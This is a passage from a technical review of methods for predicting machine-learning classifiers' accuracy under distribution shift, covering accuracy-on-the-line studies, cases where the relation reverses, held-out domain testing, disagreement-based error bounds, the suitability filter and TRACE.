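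The absence of false guarantees also suggests that the methods are conservative. If each trial had used the full 5% failure rate that auditors often allow, about 980 false guarantees would have occurred. The benchmark also showed a possible problem with weighted conformal prediction, a common way to adjust prediction sets for covariate shift. It may give false guarantees too often if an auditor uses its lower limit directly as a test of positive predictive value. Planned trials can expose a faulty method much faster than a handful of real deployments can.

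Experiments with planned shifts cannot show whether auditors choose families of shifts that include the ones they will meet. Thams and colleagues changed the attributes of generated faces, and Weber and colleagues mixed classes of photographs. In both cases, the researchers controlled which parts of the distribution changed. A new hospital, by contrast, may differ from the old one in its tests, patients, equipment and record-keeping all at once.

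Comparisons with unplanned shifts remain rare, and most are retrospective. The sepsis and satellite studies are unusual because they computed subpopulation audits from source data and then measured the same models on new data, from one new hospital and one later set of images. In both studies, the researchers already had the deployment data when they designed the comparison. The news study fixed its target in advance, but it led to refusals, so the later labels might not have been able to contradict its estimate.

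In a stronger test of a subpopulation audit, the auditor would fix the loss, the core attributes and α before anyone saw the deployment results, then report every deployment, including those where the observed risk exceeded the audited figure. Comparing several models at each site would also test the ranking, and recording each site's group shares would show which sites were outside the family. Each site also needs enough labels. With 500 labelled cases, an observed error rate of 24% has a margin of almost 4 points, so the auditor could not tell whether the site's true risk was above or below a bound of 25%.

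## How well do held-out accuracy and unlabelled deployment data predict performance under shift?

A held-out test measures risk on the source distribution, but its result may also predict how a model will perform on other distributions. If the model that is most accurate on source data usually stays the most accurate after a shift, developers can choose between models without an audit. Researchers have found this pattern across thousands of image classifiers, but they have also found cases where it disappears or reverses.

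### The case for held-out accuracy

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection steps as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

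| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the relationship between original and new accuracy well. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the original minus 20.2 points, which gives 66.7% for ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69. Both slopes are above 1, so models with higher original accuracy lost less accuracy.

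Chance cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the margin of error with 10,000 new ImageNet images is at most about 1 percentage point. Overfitting to the old test images through years of reuse does not appear to explain it either. That would have erased most of the newest models' gains over older models on the new images, but those gains were larger on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models almost regained their original accuracy.

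Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and many other shifts. They put each accuracy through the probit function, which gives the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the probability below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. They then fitted a line for each shift and calculated R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains:

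| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to a re-collected test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift. A total variation bound doesn't imply this regularity, because it allows any pattern within its limit.

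Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. Suppose each of two classes follows a normal distribution in d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by a and the spread by c, and moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the new probit accuracy is then close to a/c times the old one. If a/c is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 95% falls to about 88%. Deviations from the line shrink as d grows, in proportion to 1/√d.

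The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the line can disappear. A worst-case audit allows for such a choice, so its accuracy estimate can be far lower than the line predicts, even when both calculations are correct.

Even where accuracy after the shift is a linear function of held-out accuracy, a developer who has only source data can predict the order of the models but not their accuracy, because estimating the slope and intercept requires labelled data from after the shift. A line fitted to models between 21% and 83% accuracy is also of little use for ranking models with similar accuracy. PNASNet was 0.4 points more accurate than NASNet before the shift but slightly less accurate after it.

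### When the relation breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between tumour classifiers' held-out accuracy and their accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new slides. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

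The relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift can also become negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data and nuisance features can be enough to cause this. Nuisance features carry no information about the correct label, but a model can use them to fit mislabelled training cases. The model may lose little accuracy on source data but make many errors when those features change. The researchers prove a lower bound on linear classifiers' error after such a shift.

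A positive relation on average can hide a negative one among most cases. Suppose model B has higher held-out accuracy than model A, and a new hospital gets these results:

| Patients at the new hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 77% of patients | 80% | 78% |
| The other 23% | 50% | 70% |
| All patients | 73% | 76% |

Model B is better overall, as the held-out test predicted, but worse for more than three-quarters of patients.

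*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches standard benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy tend to be less accurate. Its method, OODSelect, records which models are right on each case from the new domain, then looks for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with held-out accuracy. For chest X-rays, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images from the new hospital system but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on about 16% of it. Other benchmarks gave smaller subsets. For recognising objects in sketches, the subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only about 6% of the images.

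A search for a reversal will tend to find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models that had played no part in the search. They also found that random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, while the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. So the reversed subsets are not just due to chance or difficult cases. However, OODSelect needs labels from the new domain, and a hospital could not easily tell which of its patients belong to the subset. For example, the group of conditions labelled "Pleural Other" was only modestly more common in the X-ray subset (68%) than overall (61%). The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better-ranked models lose. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling different cases, but in the published abstract they write that it "can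 be" one.

The benchmarks may make held-out accuracy look more predictive than it is. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps on source data but not elsewhere, such as a scanner mark that happens to accompany a disease. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in such patterns. It derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on them, and under those conditions the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift disappears. If this argument is right, the high R² values partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to collect.

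Worst-group accuracy before a shift does not necessarily predict worst-group accuracy afterwards. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found no strong correlation between the two when the link between a case's data source and its label changed. However, the comparison used only five training runs with different random seeds, which probably covered too narrow a range of accuracy for a strong correlation to appear. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, but a developer would not know it in advance.

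Source data may contain better predictors than held-out accuracy. *STAMP* (2026) ranks models by a correlation ratio calculated from pairs of source images. It tested 71 models on nine benchmarks. Across 27 models, one version of the method reached a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Like held-out accuracy, the ranking does not show how many errors the chosen model will make.

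### Testing on domains kept out of training

Developers with labelled data from several hospitals can keep one hospital out of training and test on it. A random split puts data from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can score well by using features particular to those hospitals.

Koh and colleagues' *WILDS* includes images from 323 wildlife cameras, each of which photographs the same scene repeatedly. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* that half of the cameras recorded fewer than five of the 182 species. A classifier that recognises the background can therefore rule out most species. This shortcut raises accuracy on a random split, where training and test images come from the same cameras, but not on images from new cameras.

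Testing on a held-out domain can also show whether error rates change within groups. Subpopulation audits rely on these rates staying the same. In the *WILDS* baseline for satellite images, which Irie and colleagues reproduce, the error rate in the worst region was 41.7% on a random sample from the training years and 67.7% on later images. An audit of the random sample that reweighted only the regions would have put the worst-case error at 41.7%.

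These drops do not show how common harmful shifts are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops. They also list shifts they left out because accuracy hardly changed, including some between users, product categories and driving locations.

One held-out domain is a small sample. For example, if hospitals are exchangeable, a new hospital has a 50% chance of a higher error rate than a single held-out hospital. The held-out domain may also share a shortcut with the training data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering models and found that test datasets differed greatly in how well they exposed known shortcuts. Many of the shortcuts worked across several datasets, so a model could do well on a new dataset and still depend on them.

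Irie and colleagues found that even the choice of model may not carry over between held-out domains. For the wildlife task, they selected one version of a model by its accuracy on 32 validation cameras and another by its macro F1, a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. They then tested both on 48 other cameras:

| Version selected by | Accuracy on validation cameras | Accuracy on test cameras |
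|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Macro F1 | 64.1% | 69.0% |

The 2.5-point advantage on the validation cameras disappeared on the test cameras. The figures are averages over three training runs, so the small difference there means little. The researchers point out that the validation and test cameras differ from each other as well as from the training cameras.

### Estimates from unlabelled inputs

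Once a site is known, its inputs may be available long before its labels. One simple estimate of accuracy at the site is the classifier's average confidence, the average probability it gives to its chosen class. Another method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the accuracy on that data. The share of deployment cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of deployment accuracy.

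*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies before and after a shift lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line from unlabelled data and use it to convert held-out accuracies into estimates of accuracy at the new site.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement between models can predict accuracy even when their confidence doesn't match how often they are right, contrary to what earlier theory suggested. The rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.926 on artistic versions of ImageNet classes and 0.979 on cell images, although confidence was much less accurate on the cell images. These correlations measure only whether the predictions are in the right order, not how close each one is to the true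 accuracy.

### A bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a second classifier to look for plausible labels that would make the first one fail. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the original classifier on source inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs.
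2. On data not used to train the critic, measure how often the two disagree. The disagreement discrepancy, Δ, is the rate on deployment inputs minus the rate on source inputs.
3. Add Δ and a margin for sampling error to the original classifier's held-out error.

With n labelled source cases, m unlabelled deployment cases and a failure rate δ, the bound is

R(Q) ≤ held-out error + Δ + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2nm)).

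Suppose the held-out error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of source cases and 18% of deployment cases. Then Δ is 15 points. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin is 3.4 points, so the bound is 28.4%.

Suppose the critic's answers were the true labels. Disagreement with the critic would then be error, and Δ would be exactly the rise in error from source to deployment. The bound holds if the real labels produce a rise no larger than Δ. Rosenfeld and Garg assume this is true when the critic is the most damaging linear classifier that training can find on the original network's internal features or output scores. If training misses a more damaging critic, the bound may be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore designed a loss function for training a classifier to disagree, and it found larger discrepancies than earlier ones did.

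The assumption rules out the undetectable outcome shift described earlier, in which a tenth of group A's labels change but the inputs do not. Under that shift, every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on source and deployment data, apart from chance differences, so Δ is about zero. The bound would be about 13.4%, which is below the true error of 16%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with several training methods. They reported results separately for domain-adversarial training, which makes source and deployment inputs hard to tell apart in the network's features. This also makes it hard for a critic to treat them differently, so the researchers expected some failures. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted figure, and the average gap between the two:

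| Method | Error within prediction | Average gap | Error within prediction, domain-adversarial | Average gap, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points | 3% | 10.9 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 29% | 6.7 points | 13% | 8.5 points |
| Disagreement bound, output scores | 99% | 14.9 points | 75% | 9.5 points |
| Disagreement bound, all features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points |
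| Output scores, no sampling margin | 76% | 8.9 points | 43% | 6.4 points |

The confidence methods aim for accurate estimates, not upper bounds. An estimate equally likely to be too high or too low would cover the true error about half the time, but these did so in at most 29% of cases. They usually overstated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was low. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct the rival methods by scaling or shifting their predictions based on the other datasets. The corrected methods still fell short of the intended coverage and had larger average gaps than the disagreement bound.

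The bound is reliable but loose. With output scores, its average gap was more than twice that of average thresholded confidence. Using deployment labels, the researchers confirmed with high probability that the assumption held for more than half of the datasets. The bound is guaranteed only if the assumption is true, which a developer without those labels cannot check this way.

### The suitability filter and TRACE

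Some developers only need to know whether accuracy at a new site will be acceptable. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) test whether accuracy there falls below held-out accuracy by more than a chosen margin, m. They train a logistic regression on labelled source data to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's answers is right, using 12 signals such as its confidence. They then compare the average estimate on held-out data with the average on the new site's inputs. The filter returns "suitable" if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new site's average is lower by more than m, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

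In tests on satellite images with m set to zero, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, which happened in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments. But all the experiments reused the same 46 groups of images as new sites and the same three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

The filter's 5% limit on false approvals holds only if the predicted accuracy is right at both sites or the developer corrects for its errors. If the prediction is 2 points too high on held-out data and 8 points too high at the new site, a margin of 5 points must become 5 + 2 − 8, or −1. The predicted accuracy must then be at least 1 point higher at the new site than on held-out data. Measuring the 8-point error requires labels from the new site. Pouget and colleagues did not make this correction in their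 experiments. They designed the filter for covariate shift and average accuracy, so it could approve a site where the classifier does badly on one group.

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, which is how a change of model affects risk on the source distribution rather than at a new site. For example, a hospital might update its model with data from a second hospital's new scanners and want to know whether the update harms its original patients. *TRACE* bounds the size of the change in risk by the sum of four terms: the gap between training and true error for each of the two models, the difference between the models' outputs, and a penalty for the shift in inputs. The penalty is the Lρ term of a Wasserstein bound, but L comes from a high percentile of observed gradients rather than a proven maximum, so the total is a diagnostic and not a certificate.

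The separate parts can help explain a harmful update. In one experiment, Anjidani and colleagues adapted a model from photographs to paintings, choosing new training images that brought the two sets of features closer together. As the number of chosen images rose from 50 to 250, the difference between the old and new models' outputs more than doubled, and the change in source risk grew from 3.35 to 4.48. The distance between the features fell from 0.177 to 0.098 over the same range, so someone watching only that distance would have thought the adaptation was going well.

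In another test, a simplified TRACE score ranked 20 candidate updates by their effect on source risk, with a rank correlation of 0.94. At one chosen threshold, it separated harmful updates from safe ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but a simple confidence score reached 0.98. With so few candidates, the difference is weak evidence that TRACE is better. A hospital that still has labelled source data can measure the change in risk directly, so TRACE's breakdown is probably more useful than its score.

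### When the deployment site is unknown

The methods differ most in the data they need:

| Method | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Labelled source data | Source risk, and often the order of models after a shift |
| Held-out domains | Labelled data from several domains | Risk on domains absent from training |
| Confidence and agreement | Labelled source data and deployment inputs | An estimate of deployment accuracy |
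| Disagreement bound | The same | An upper limit on deployment error, if the assumption about the critic holds |
| Suitability filter | The same, plus some deployment labels for its guarantee | "Suitable" or "inconclusive" |
| TRACE | Old and new models, with labelled data from both domains | Reasons for a change in source risk |
| Worst-case audit | Labelled source data and a chosen admissible family | The highest risk over that family, estimated or bounded |

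A company that plans to sell a diagnostic model to hospitals it has not yet identified has no deployment inputs. It can use a held-out test, held-out domains if its data cover several hospitals, or a worst-case audit.

Some audits would not help the company choose between models. For classification error, the total variation and Hellinger bounds depend only on the held-out error rate and the radius, so at any fixed radius they never reverse the held-out order. An audit with core attributes can rank models differently from the held-out test. Suppose two models have 10% held-out error. One errs on 10% of cases in every group, while the other has the error rates of the running example, from 5% in group A to 40% in group D. At α = 20%, their worst-case errors are 10% and 25%. The satellite-image study by Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison.

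The audit also shows which patients account for the difference, so the company can collect more data on group D or warn buyers about that group. Held-out domains can reveal changes within groups, which the audit assumes do not happen, but only changes that occurred at the sampled hospitals. The audit can cover mixes of patients that none of those hospitals had.

When a hospital comes forward, the company can replace the worst-case mix of groups with the hospital's actual mix and use a sample of labelled cases to test whether the error rates within the groups have changed.
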